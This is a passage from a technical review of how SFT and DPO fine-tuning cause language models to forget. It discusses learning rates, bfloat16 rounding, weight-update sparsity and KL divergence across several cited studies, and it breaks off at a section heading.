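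DPO largely preserved the knowledge, maths and coding scores, and Llama's reasoning score fell by only 1.2%. Reply length fell by at most 6.7%. Multilingual ability was again the weak point, with losses of around 9%. Qwen also lost 5.3% on tests of tool use, in which a model must choose an external function and supply the right arguments.

The models also became somewhat less likely to refuse unsafe requests, with refusal scores falling by 7.1% for Llama and 1.1% for Qwen. These drops are small compared with the changes seen in the SFT results, but they could matter more to a developer than a large change in formatting.

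GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a model's own sampled answers, also caused little forgetting. When the researchers used it to train the three mid-sized models on legal data, average scores fell by about 4%, closer to DPO's result than to SFT's, although Llama lost more than the others in following instructions and producing valid formats. The low forgetting may therefore come from something DPO shares with reinforcement learning and SFT lacks.

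### Is the gap a matter of training settings?

In the main runs, SFT's peak learning rate was 10⁻⁶, five times DPO's 2 × 10⁻⁷, but summed over all steps, SFT's learning rate was only about 1.5 times DPO's. SFT's rate fell during training to a quarter of its peak, averaging about 6 × 10⁻⁷, while DPO's stayed constant after a short warm-up. DPO also took about twice as many steps, because it had 2.1 times as many examples at a similar batch size. The size of each step under Adam depends mainly on the learning rate, so the summed rate is a rough measure of how much training each model received. By that measure, the two differed much less in training than in forgetting, where the difference was roughly fivefold.

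That total is only a rough guide to how far a model moves, because steps in different directions partly cancel. Forgetting also doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to movement. So Thede and colleagues also ran a comparison that matched the number of training examples, the share from each domain, the learning rate and the effective batch size. They report an average change of −2.71% for DPO under matched conditions, compared with −2.43% in the original set-up. The figure for SFT is −12.66%.

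The researchers do not state which learning rate the two methods shared. They quote two averages for DPO and only one for SFT, which suggests that they reran DPO with SFT's settings. If so, DPO forgot only slightly more at five times its original learning rate, which is good evidence that the low rate was not protecting it from forgetting. If they instead lowered SFT's rate to DPO's, the result would be even stronger, because SFT would have lost 12.66% at only 2 × 10⁻⁷.

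The controlled run matched the share of legal or medical examples but not the text itself, so the wording of the answers remains a possible cause. The run does rule out the learning rate and the amount of data as the main explanation. Training SFT on the chosen responses from the same preference pairs would have been a closer match.

The DPO runs also used a modified loss. Their listed settings include "RPO α = 0.2", which normally means an added SFT term, weighted by 0.2, that raises the likelihood of the chosen response. If this term is averaged over the tokens of a 100-token answer, its gradient for each token is scaled by 0.2/100 = 0.002, compared with 0.05 for the preference term at the start of training with β = 0.1. The preference term therefore dominates until its weight has fallen substantially. The SFT term could stop chosen responses from losing probability, a known problem with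 DPO, and may have helped keep the models stable. It also makes the results less informative about plain DPO.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MetaGDPO*, trained small reasoning models with a variant of DPO that compares neighbouring answers in a ranked group of ten. Qwen3-8B's average over 12 benchmarks rose from 79.0 to 80.9 with this method, but fell to 70.2 with SFT on LIMO, a set of 817 difficult maths problems. However, the DPO variant used 5,000 questions that the researchers had selected partly to reinforce knowledge the models already had. For two other models, SFT on a small safety dataset raised the average by more than the DPO variant did. Because the training data differed so much between runs, these results can't isolate the effect of the loss.

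### Did DPO forget less because it learned less?

A model that learns nothing forgets nothing, so low forgetting only counts in a method's favour if the method also taught the model something. Thede and colleagues chose different learning rates for the main runs so that SFT and DPO would reach comparable performance in the new domain. They also report each model's in-domain results, and the medians across the seven models show that the two methods often taught different things:

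| In-domain test | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning tasks) | +1.23% | +3.16% | +1.44% |
| Judging the strength of health advice | +3.55% | +3.11% | +6.05% |
| Classifying causal claims in medical text | +34.20% | +3.97% | +26.31% |
| Medical answers preferred to the original model's | 30.4% | 79.2% | 84.5% |

(The first three rows show changes relative to the original model. The last shows how often a language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's answer, so 50% would mean no change.)

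On the legal tasks, DPO gained more than SFT for five of the seven models, including Llama 8B, which gained 15.4% with DPO and 9.6% with SFT. Llama was also one of the families that SFT damaged most in the general tests, so for Llama, DPO did better on both learning and retention. With either method, the 80- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models stayed within about 1% of their original legal scores.

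All seven models scored higher at classifying causal claims after SFT than after DPO, often by a wide margin. DPO made some models worse at this task. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 44.7% of its original score after DPO and gained 34.2% after SFT. An average over general benchmarks doesn't capture this loss, which is in the medical domain that DPO was supposed to teach. SFT may have done better partly because the medical SFT data included causality detection, while the medical preference pairs concerned the quality of advice.

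The pattern reverses in the last row, probably for the same reason. The preference pairs taught the models what good medical advice looks like, and the test compares answers on how good their advice is. The SFT models' answers lost most of these comparisons, likely in part because they were much shorter. Each method did best on the test that resembled its own data, so the two can't be matched on a single measure of how much the model learned.

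DPO's low forgetting therefore doesn't come simply from a failure to learn. On the legal data, DPO seems to teach the model as much as SFT does while causing less forgetting. On the medical data, whether it does so depends on whether the goal is better advice or more accurate classification, so the in-domain results don't support the claim in general.

### What happens when one stage follows the other

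Running DPO after SFT restored some of the lost performance. Llama's instruction-following score was 13.5% below the original after SFT and only 1.7% below it after DPO. Its coverage of the points in a reference answer was 14.1% below the original after SFT and 4.8% above it after DPO. Maths scores also partly recovered, but coding results were less consistent. Thede and colleagues caution that a higher score may not mean the original behaviour has returned, because a model might cover more points by padding its answers.

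The reference model may have contributed to this recovery. The paper describes DPO's reference as the original instruction-tuned model and mentions no exception for the two-stage runs. If those runs also used it, the pairs started with unequal weights, as in the second run of Pre-DPO. At β = 0.1, a pair would start with a weight of 0.73 if SFT had shifted the odds by 10 nats towards the rejected response, and 0.27 if it had shifted them by 10 nats towards the chosen one. DPO would then have given the most weight to the pairs that SFT had shifted furthest towards the rejected response. An ordinary pipeline uses the SFT model as its reference, so it would not have this advantage.

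Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that when a model goes through SFT and DPO in sequence, it gradually forgets the first stage during the second, whichever method comes first. They measure forgetting by the training objectives. For example, the DPO loss rises again when SFT follows DPO.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, which the reference model considers equally likely. The preference data favour A over B, but the SFT data contain B as the target. DPO first raises the odds of A, and SFT then raises the odds of B until B is about 150 times as probable as A, a difference of about 5 nats in log probability. With β = 1, the SFT loss is now below 0.01 but the DPO loss is about 5, so their average is about 2.5. If training had stopped when A and B were equally likely, each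 loss would have been 0.69. More SFT raises the average further, because this stage of training doesn't use the preference data.

Fernando and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model in which only the final layer is trained, first with DPO and then with SFT. For some datasets, the result stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two losses, however long each stage runs. This holds for any compromise that gives both losses some weight. The theorem shows that such datasets exist, but not how common they are. It also concerns forgetting what the model learned in the previous stage, which may have nothing to do with pretrained knowledge.

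Their remedy is to alternate between the two losses. In one version, a weighted random choice before each update selects an SFT or a DPO step, so neither dataset goes unused for long. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the alternating methods raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by up to 3% and the win rate on the preference data by up to 31%, compared with sequential training. Training on both losses in every step would achieve a similar balance but needs considerably more memory.

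These findings are easier to reconcile if DPO partly undoes SFT, which would count as recovery when SFT had done harm and as forgetting when SFT had taught something useful. Both occurred in the experiments by Thede and colleagues. For Llama 8B, SFT lowered the health-advice score by 33.8%, and DPO afterwards brought it to 35.3% above the original. On causal claims, SFT raised the same model's score by 17.5%, and adding DPO left it 49.2% below the original.

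### SFT forgets much less with gentler settings

A comparison of methods is fair only if each is run well, and many reports of severe forgetting come from SFT runs with needlessly aggressive settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three new tasks, using seven learning rates and three batch sizes (the number of examples used for each update). They measured the gain on the new task and the change in nine older abilities, including general knowledge, maths, coding and refusing harmful requests.

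On a task that required the model to call software tools, one SFT run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64. It raised accuracy from 41.2% to 67.4%, but the average score on six older benchmarks fell from 65.0% to 54.3%. A second run, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, reached 66.3% on the new task and averaged 63.5% on the older benchmarks. A researcher who looked only at the new task would have chosen the first run, which scored about one point higher there but more than nine points lower on the older benchmarks.

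Joshi and colleagues also revisited the experiments in *Retaining by Doing*, which had found that SFT causes far more forgetting than reinforcement learning. They reproduced the forgetting when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer MMLU questions using SFT settings like the original ones, and scores on other tasks fell by 33 points. With a fifth of the learning rate and a batch size of 16 instead of 128, scores on those tasks rose by 0.6 points. The gain on MMLU also increased from 9.3 to 12.1 points, about the same gain as with GRPO.

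This makes large reported losses hard to interpret on their own. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT reduced general capabilities by 33.2 points on average. Joshi and colleagues eliminated a loss of almost exactly that size in one case by changing two settings. According to Joshi and colleagues, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that a smaller learning rate can reduce the damage while preserving comparable performance on the new task.

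Much of the loss in the aggressive runs also came from a reduced ability to write a valid answer. In the tool-use run with the higher learning rate, the instruction-following score fell from 73.3% to 40.1%, while MMLU fell only from 71.8% to 70.5%. At the highest learning rate across all three tasks, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that required free-form writing and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. As in the experiments on spurious forgetting, the model may still have knowledge that it can no longer use. But the two kinds of test also cover different subjects, so Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats to find out.

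Forgetting does not depend on the learning rate alone, and a lower rate can make it worse. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes one such case, in which Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, was trained for one pass on reasoning examples. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. At 10⁻⁵, it fell to 40.5%, and the model also learned less, reaching 28.7% on a set of competition maths problems instead of 44.3%. A second pass at the lower rate raised the maths score to 39.0% but left instruction-following at 41.6%. One possible explanation is that the runs at the lower rate stopped partway through a change of style, after the model had lost its old style but before it could reliably produce the new one.

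An excessive learning rate is unlikely to explain why SFT did worse than DPO in Thede and colleagues' comparison, because they already used a rate of 10⁻⁶ for SFT, a tenth of the one that worked well for tool use. They trained on far more examples, 60,000 instead of a few thousand, and they counted changes in length and formatting that Joshi and colleagues did not measure. The difference in what they measured could account for much of the apparent conflict, since SFT's largest losses were in length and formatting.

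### The trade-off between learning and forgetting

The choice of method can matter even after careful tuning, although it made little difference on two of the three tasks that Joshi and colleagues tried. On the third, questions from the American bar exam, no setting gave SFT a large gain with only a small loss of older abilities. The best overall balance raised accuracy by 23.3 points and lowered the older abilities by 9.9. When the average loss was limited to 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points, while a method in which the model learns from its own sampled answers gained 18.5.

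Thede and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tried to make SFT gentler. Using LoRA on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. Higher rates consistently improved legal performance but increased forgetting. They also tried merging, which blends the trained model's weights with the original's. Giving the original more influence preserved more general ability but reduced the legal gains. Replacing the legal data with general instruction data helped some abilities and hurt others.

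The two studies disagree more about where a typical SFT run falls on the trade-off than about the trade-off itself. Using a low learning rate sacrifices little performance on the new task once that performance has levelled off, as it had in the tool-use runs. It sacrifices more when a higher rate would still bring substantial gains, as in the legal LoRA runs. A developer can't tell which situation applies from the new task's score alone, and even an average over older abilities can hide large changes in individual ones. In the best-balanced run on chemistry questions, Joshi and colleagues recorded an average loss of only 1.4 points, but instruction-following had fallen by 9 points while coding had improved by almost 6.

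A full comparison would measure this trade-off across many runs of both methods, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for SFT and reinforcement learning. Thede and colleagues varied the learning rate only for SFT with LoRA, and their main results give one SFT run and one DPO run for each model and domain. Joshi and colleagues explored many settings for SFT but left DPO as an open question. On present evidence, DPO preserves more of the original model than SFT does at ordinary settings, particularly the model's writing habits. Its advantage in preserving knowledge could be much smaller when SFT is carefully tuned.

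## Do the model's weights change less under DPO?

In published models, DPO changes far fewer weights than SFT. In one 8-billion-parameter model, DPO left about four-fifths of the stored weights unchanged, while SFT on models of the same family left less than a sixth unchanged. Much of the gap seems to come from DPO's lower learning rates and the low-precision format used to store weights, neither of which is part of the loss function. The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much a model has forgotten.

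### Counting the weights that stay the same

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from before and after each training stage. They measured update sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged, and counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, and 95.2% in the 70-billion version. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the three cases the researchers measured, two of which were the SFT stages that preceded DPO in the same Tülu models.

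Other preference and reinforcement learning methods gave results like DPO's, with 68.5% to 96.0% of weights unchanged in the main comparison. The reference model doesn't seem to be the reason, because SimPO doesn't use one and still left 76% to 91% of the weights unchanged in four models. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model with GRPO themselves, removing the KL penalty lowered the share of unchanged weights only from 69.8% to 68.8%.

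The weights that do change are spread throughout the network, with a similar share in every layer and in almost every weight matrix within a layer. The exception is the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers and hardly change.

To find out whether the unchanged weights mattered, the researchers repeated a DPO run and updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted model averaged 41.9 on five reasoning and science tests, against 40.3 for the unrestricted one, and 94% of the two models' weights matched. With a looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴, all of them matched, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because two copies of a weight that each moved by 5 × 10⁻⁵ in opposite directions would also count as matching.

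Mukherjee and colleagues also trained two DPO models that differed only in the random seed. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. They take this as a sign that the pretrained model contains a particular subnetwork that later training tends to use.

### Why a sparse update can have full rank

The update to a weight matrix is the matrix of new weights minus the old ones. Its rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the other chosen rows. Rank and sparsity measure different things, as a small example shows.

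Suppose a layer has a 4 × 4 weight matrix. Adding 0.001 to every entry changes all 16 weights, but the update has rank 1 because its rows are identical. Adding 0.001 only to the four diagonal entries leaves 75% of the weights unchanged, but the update has rank 4, the maximum, because no row is a linear combination of the others. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the same diagonal update changes about 0.02% of the weights and still has full rank.

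In Tülu 3 8B, the average rank of the DPO updates was 99.8% of the maximum. DPO therefore doesn't behave like LoRA, which forces every update to have a low rank. But rank is a poor measure of how much the weights changed, because it counts every independent direction, however small the change along it. Scattered rounding errors are enough to produce full rank. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates with all the methods they compared, including SFT.

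### Sparse SFT and dense DPO

DPO doesn't always produce sparser updates than SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model on its own answers, after filtering out the bad ones, and about 91% of the weights stayed the same. They also report two DPO cases where the training answers were unlike what the model would have written, and only about 7% of the weights stayed the same. They conclude that the main cause of sparsity is training on text close to the model's own output.

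The two DPO cases are weak evidence. One is Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model based on Mistral 7B, for which the paper gives 6.8% in the text and 7.7% in a table. Zephyr's developers put it through SFT before DPO, although the researchers present it as DPO without an earlier SFT stage. The paper doesn't say which checkpoint Zephyr was compared with. If it was the raw Mistral model, the figure covers both stages, and SFT alone could account for nearly all of the change. The other case is a Llama 3.1 8B model, whose DPO figure of 6.8% is identical to the SFT figure in the row above. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error.

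Another of their results fits the explanation badly. ORPO, a method that adds a preference term to the SFT loss, left 76.9% of the weights unchanged when applied to Mistral 7B. That run started from a raw pretrained model and used answers from a fixed dataset, so the training text should have been unfamiliar to the model.

The idea is that a model needs little updating to learn from text it already finds likely. This argument is incomplete under Adam, because small gradients don't by themselves lead to small steps. Familiar text could still lead to smaller steps if its gradients often point in opposite directions and cancel, but the paper doesn't test this. It also doesn't give the learning rate for the SFT run on the model's own answers, and the learning rate strongly affects whether a weight appears to change.

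### How rounding hides small steps

All the models in this comparison store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 7 binary digits for the fractional part. The format has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ (about 0.0156) and 2⁻⁵ (about 0.0313), where neighbouring values are 0.0156/128 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ apart. The weight has to move by more than half that distance, about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, before it rounds to a different value.

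Most training software avoids this problem by keeping a master copy of every weight in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing. The optimiser adds its steps to the master copy, and the model computes with a bfloat16 version rounded from it. Small steps then add up in the master copy until the rounded value changes. Some developers save memory by applying each step directly to the bfloat16 weight, without a master copy. A step that is too small then has no effect, and the next one starts from the same value.

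When successive gradients agree, a step under Adam is about as large as the learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in their DPO experiment on Tülu 3. A rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would be ordinary for SFT. For steps of exactly those sizes, the arithmetic is:

| | Steps of 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Steps of 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in one direction before a weight of 0.02 changes, with a master copy | 123 | 4 |
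| Typical number if each step goes up or down at random | About 15,000 | About 9 |
| Steps needed without a master copy | It never changes | It never changes |
| Approximate size below which one step can change a weight | 0.00024 | 0.0078 |

The second row matters because gradients vary between batches. If a weight's updates have no consistent direction, its distance from its starting value grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Such a weight may never visibly change in a DPO run, although it would change almost at once in SFT.

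Rounding could also explain why the normalisation layers change so little. Their weights are often just below 1, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.004 apart. At steps of 5 × 10⁻⁷, such a weight would need nearly 4,000 steps in the same direction before it rounded to the next value. Rounding may also explain part of the overlap between runs. Bfloat16 values are closer together near zero, so small weights change more easily, and two runs from the same model will tend to change the same small weights, regardless of their function in the model.

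### Typical learning rates

The learning rates in the table are fairly typical. The DPO runs described so far used peak rates between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, while the SFT rates ranged from 10⁻⁶ to several times 10⁻⁵. The SFT rate is therefore often ten times the DPO rate, and the difference can be much larger.

Such a difference in learning rate would produce a large gap in sparsity even if the two losses had the same effect on the weights. Comparing public checkpoints can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate, because developers choose a different rate for each stage.

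### What happens in 32-bit weights

Direct measurements support the rounding explanation, although most come from reinforcement learning. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, recorded which weights of a 30-billion-parameter model changed between successive updates. In a run with GRPO, 0.6% of the bfloat16 weights changed at a typical update, but more than 99% of the float32 master weights did. The same updates changed 2.4% of the weights after rounding to float16, which has three more binary digits of precision than bfloat16, and less than 0.1% after rounding to an 8-bit format.

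These figures are per update, so they are much smaller than the share of weights that differ by the end of training. They show that nearly every weight was changing and the storage format determined how many of those changes were visible.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that in GRPO runs on five models, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. They attribute this mainly to the learning rate. At their rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, they could predict from the sizes of the weights alone that 95% to 98% would keep the same bfloat16 value after one step. Training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so reinforcement learning has to use rates at which few bfloat16 values change per step.

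These findings weaken one of Mukherjee and colleagues' interpretations. They inferred from a series of checkpoints that about 70% of the weights in one reinforcement learning run were never touched. But a weight's bfloat16 value can stay the same even if its gradient isn't zero, because the master copy may change many times without crossing a rounding boundary.

To test whether the sparsity was useful, Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training entirely in float32. The resulting models performed identically, but their updates were no longer sparse. This suggests that leaving most weights exactly unchanged was not important to what the model learned or kept. The researchers did not run DPO, but rounding works the same way whatever the loss, so DPO would very likely lose its sparsity in float32 too.

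Developers usually release the bfloat16 version of a model, so weights that are unchanged in bfloat16 after DPO are also unchanged in the copy people use. But this sparsity isn't evidence that DPO updated only a few weights during training.

### SFT and DPO under both formats

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, trained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with both SFT and DPO, once with float32 master weights and once with updates applied directly to bfloat16 weights. The best learning rate was lower with master weights, and the difference was especially clear for DPO. They attribute this to rounding, which removes so many small updates that training without master weights needs a higher learning rate to have the same effect.

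For SFT on a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model, their method selected a learning rate of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ with a master copy and 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, eight times as high, without one. Both models then solved 64.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Comparing the learning rates of two published runs can therefore be misleading if only one of them kept a master copy.

Chen and colleagues also argue that, without a master copy, the share of weights that change in a single training step is roughly proportional to the learning rate, until the rate is high enough for most of the intended changes to survive rounding. Below that point, halving the rate halves the size of the intended changes and roughly halves the number that survive rounding. Measurements of how much of each update's intended effect survived rounding fit this account.

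Their main results concern the best learning rate, so they don't show how many weights each loss would change under matched conditions. But rounding affected the best rate similarly in their SFT and DPO runs. A direct test would be to train the same starting model with each loss, at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps, and compare the float32 weights.

### The tolerance matters too

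In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to the fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart, so the rule can count a weight as unchanged even though its stored value is different. Their example is a weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which moves it past more than a hundred possible values but still counts as no change. They instead use a relative tolerance that counts two weights as equal only if their stored values are identical.

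In Mukherjee and colleagues' appendix, the share of weights that DPO left unchanged falls when the tolerance is 10⁻⁸, from 81.4% to 76.0% for Tülu 3 8B and from 95.2% to 87.6% for the 70-billion-parameter model. DPO therefore changed about 12% of the larger model's weights rather than 5%.

The choice of tolerance changed the measured share of unchanged weights by more than 20 percentage points in two models that appear in separate studies. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the fixed tolerance and found 77.4% of the weights unchanged in DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small maths model trained with reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues compared the same model with the same starting point and found 53.8%. For DeepCoder-1.5B, the two figures are 70.3% and 45.5%.

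SFT still changes more weights than reinforcement learning on either measure. With the stricter rule, Zhu and colleagues found that 0.6% to 18.8% of weights were unchanged after SFT, compared with 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning. The ranges overlap in Wu and colleagues' data, where one SFT model had 60.4% of its weights unchanged and one reinforcement learning model had 46.5%, but those two models had different starting points. Among models with the same starting point, every reinforcement learning model had more unchanged weights than every SFT model.

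### Is rounding the whole explanation?

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes updates look sparse. When they raised the learning rate in a reinforcement learning run, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. But they argue that rounding can't fully explain it, because their training software kept float32 master weights, in which small steps could add up. A weight could therefore stay the same over a long run only if its steps were consistently small or cancelled out. They attribute this to the shape of the pretrained network, which makes training change some weights more than others.

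Their evidence is that training changed many of the same weights in five models that had the same starting point but were trained on different data and with different reinforcement learning methods. In a typical matrix of one middle layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The changed weights formed visible stripes along particular rows and columns.

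The researchers then altered the starting model without changing its outputs. In one layer, they rotated two weight matrices so that the rotations cancelled, and in another they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units that pass information between tokens. After they trained the altered model, the overlap with an unaltered run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues took this as proof that the structure of the pretrained weights causes the pattern.

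That conclusion seems right, but the structure could be simpler than the researchers suggest. Rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are large and which are small. If small weights change visibly because the representable values near them are close together, the rotation would move the visible changes to new places, as the experiment found. The researchers find that small weights change more often than chance would predict. Rounding alone doesn't obviously explain the stripes, so something else seems to be involved, but we can't tell how much from the overlap figures.

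### What happens to the structure inside the matrices

Counting changed weights doesn't measure how they work together. A weight matrix turns a list of numbers representing the text so far into another list, and it amplifies some patterns in the input much more than others. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds these patterns, called singular directions, and measures how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. If training doesn't change the strongest directions or their strengths, the matrix probably still does most of what it did before.

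Zhu and colleagues compared the strongest directions before and after training. Reinforcement learning rotated them only slightly and left their strengths almost identical, while SFT rotated them considerably more and changed their strengths. In one comparison, two models trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with each method, had reached similar maths performance, so the difference between them doesn't simply reflect how much each had learned.

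They also examined one DPO model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct after preference training, and found the same small rotations and nearly unchanged strengths. This is the most direct evidence here that DPO leaves a model's internal structure largely in place. But it comes from one model, with no SFT model trained from the same starting point for comparison. Its weights may also have moved little because of a low learning rate rather than DPO itself, since either would produce much the same pattern.

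The researchers also looked at what they call principal weights, the individual entries that contribute most to the strongest directions. Reinforcement learning changed these less often than chance would predict, and the DPO model showed a similar pattern. Rounding seriously complicates this result, because principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides larger changes in large weights than in small ones. A training method that moved all weights equally would therefore also appear to avoid them.

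A separate experiment by Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by controlling which weights can change. They repeated a reinforcement learning run several times, freezing a different part of the network each time. Training only the principal weights worked worst. Training the remaining weights together with the smallest ones, about 70% of the total, closely followed an ordinary run and reached a similar accuracy. Reinforcement learning can therefore succeed without changing the weights that matter most to the original structure. The experiment did not include DPO.

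SFT may also change different parts of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter models that Wu and colleagues examined, SFT substantially changed the output head, while reinforcement learning changed it much less. The output head is the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. The model uses this layer for every prompt, so changing it could alter the model's wording throughout without altering the facts stored in earlier layers. This would fit the losses in length and formatting that Thede and colleagues found after SFT, although nobody measured those losses and the output head in the same models.

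None of these measurements tests whether a particular fact survives or whether the model can still recall it. A shift like the one Palit and colleagues found, which made all the old facts inaccessible at once, could be small and leave the strongest directions almost intact, yet still greatly reduce what the model can recall. Preserved structure makes it more likely that the knowledge is still there, but it isn't evidence that the model can use it.

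Wu and colleagues give another reason not to treat sparse updates as minor, since their results suggest that a small set of changes can account for much of a model's behaviour. They averaged the weights of two reinforcement learning models and tested the result on grade-school maths problems. Each model did well on its own, but every standard method of merging them lowered performance, whereas merging two SFT models raised it. The sparse updates of the two reinforcement learning models pointed in almost unrelated directions.

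### Weight change as a predictor of forgetting

A smaller change in the weights would still be useful evidence if it reliably went with less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in a network small enough to train many times. They first trained it to recognise handwritten digits and clothing. They then trained it further only on telling even digits from odd ones, using SFT or reinforcement learning, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

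For each possible predictor, they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means no relationship.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes in all weights | 0.34 |
| Size of the change, with more weight on parameters that matter to the old task | 0.58 |
| Largest amplification by the update matrix (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
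| Change in the network's internal signals (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |

The simplest measure of weight change accounts for about a third of the variation in forgetting. The second measure should have an advantage, because it uses information about the old task that a developer would rarely have, but it still leaves more than 40% unexplained. The KL divergence from the original model on the new task accounts for 96%. Some networks' weights changed a great deal without much forgetting, and other networks forgot after small changes.

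A three-layer toy network may not behave like a language model, and an R² of 0.58 is well above zero, so weight change does carry some information, particularly when the differences are large. But these measures take the size of each change into account. A count of unchanged weights would probably do worse, because it treats a weight that moved by one rounding step the same as one that doubled.

The SFT runs of Thede and colleagues support the same conclusion. At their low peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.02 needs more than 60 steps in one direction before its bfloat16 value changes, so SFT probably left many weights unchanged. SFT still caused far more forgetting than DPO.

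## Is the cause the loss or the data it is trained on?

The choice of training text and the amount of training probably affect forgetting more than the choice between SFT's loss and a preference loss. The best evidence is an experiment in which models trained with a preference loss much like DPO's forgot about as much as models trained with SFT, when both were trained on other models' answers. Thede and colleagues, however, found that DPO causes far less forgetting than SFT. The two experiments differ in so many ways that neither alone can show whether the loss or the data is the main cause.

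### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In the small image network of Shenfeld and colleagues, KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task predicted forgetting far better than changes in the weights did. The network sorted even digits from odd ones by choosing one of the ten digit labels, and any label of the correct parity was accepted. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct, so two models could have equal scores but differ greatly in this divergence. Language tasks are similar, because many different texts can contain the correct answer.

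In its initial training, the network learned to choose at random among the correct labels. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, it gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. Reinforcement learning rewards any even label, so the network can keep its probability spread across all five. In one of the SFT versions, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1. The two kinds of training could then end like this:

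| | Label 0 | Each other even label | Each odd label | KL(π₀ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Trained network that keeps the spread | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.14 nats |
| Trained network that always picks 0 | 0.99 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 3.6 nats |

Both trained networks are right at least 99% of the time, but one has moved about 25 times as far as the other.

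Forgetting of the clothing task rose with KL(π₀ ‖ π) along a single curve (R² = 0.96) across roughly 500 runs per method, counting checkpoints saved during training. A second SFT version, which labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5, gave a different trade-off between learning and forgetting but fell on the same curve. The opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), fit the data nearly as well (R² = 0.93), so the experiment gives only a weak reason to prefer one direction over the other.

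To test whether the distance itself mattered, the researchers worked out the distribution of labels that would keep the network as close as possible to its starting point while always being correct. This distribution is the network's starting probabilities with the wrong labels removed and the rest scaled up to add to 1. In the example, each even label would get 0.2. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. So in this small network, the SFT loss did no harm of its own, and the amount of forgetting depended on the labels.

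The relationship is weaker in language models. In experiments with Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, the same divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the rest to noise in their estimates. They also compared each trained model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the new task, with those of the starting model. The similarity, where 1 means no change, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, although both had reached similar accuracy on the new task. SFT showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

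### A preference loss that forgot as much as SFT

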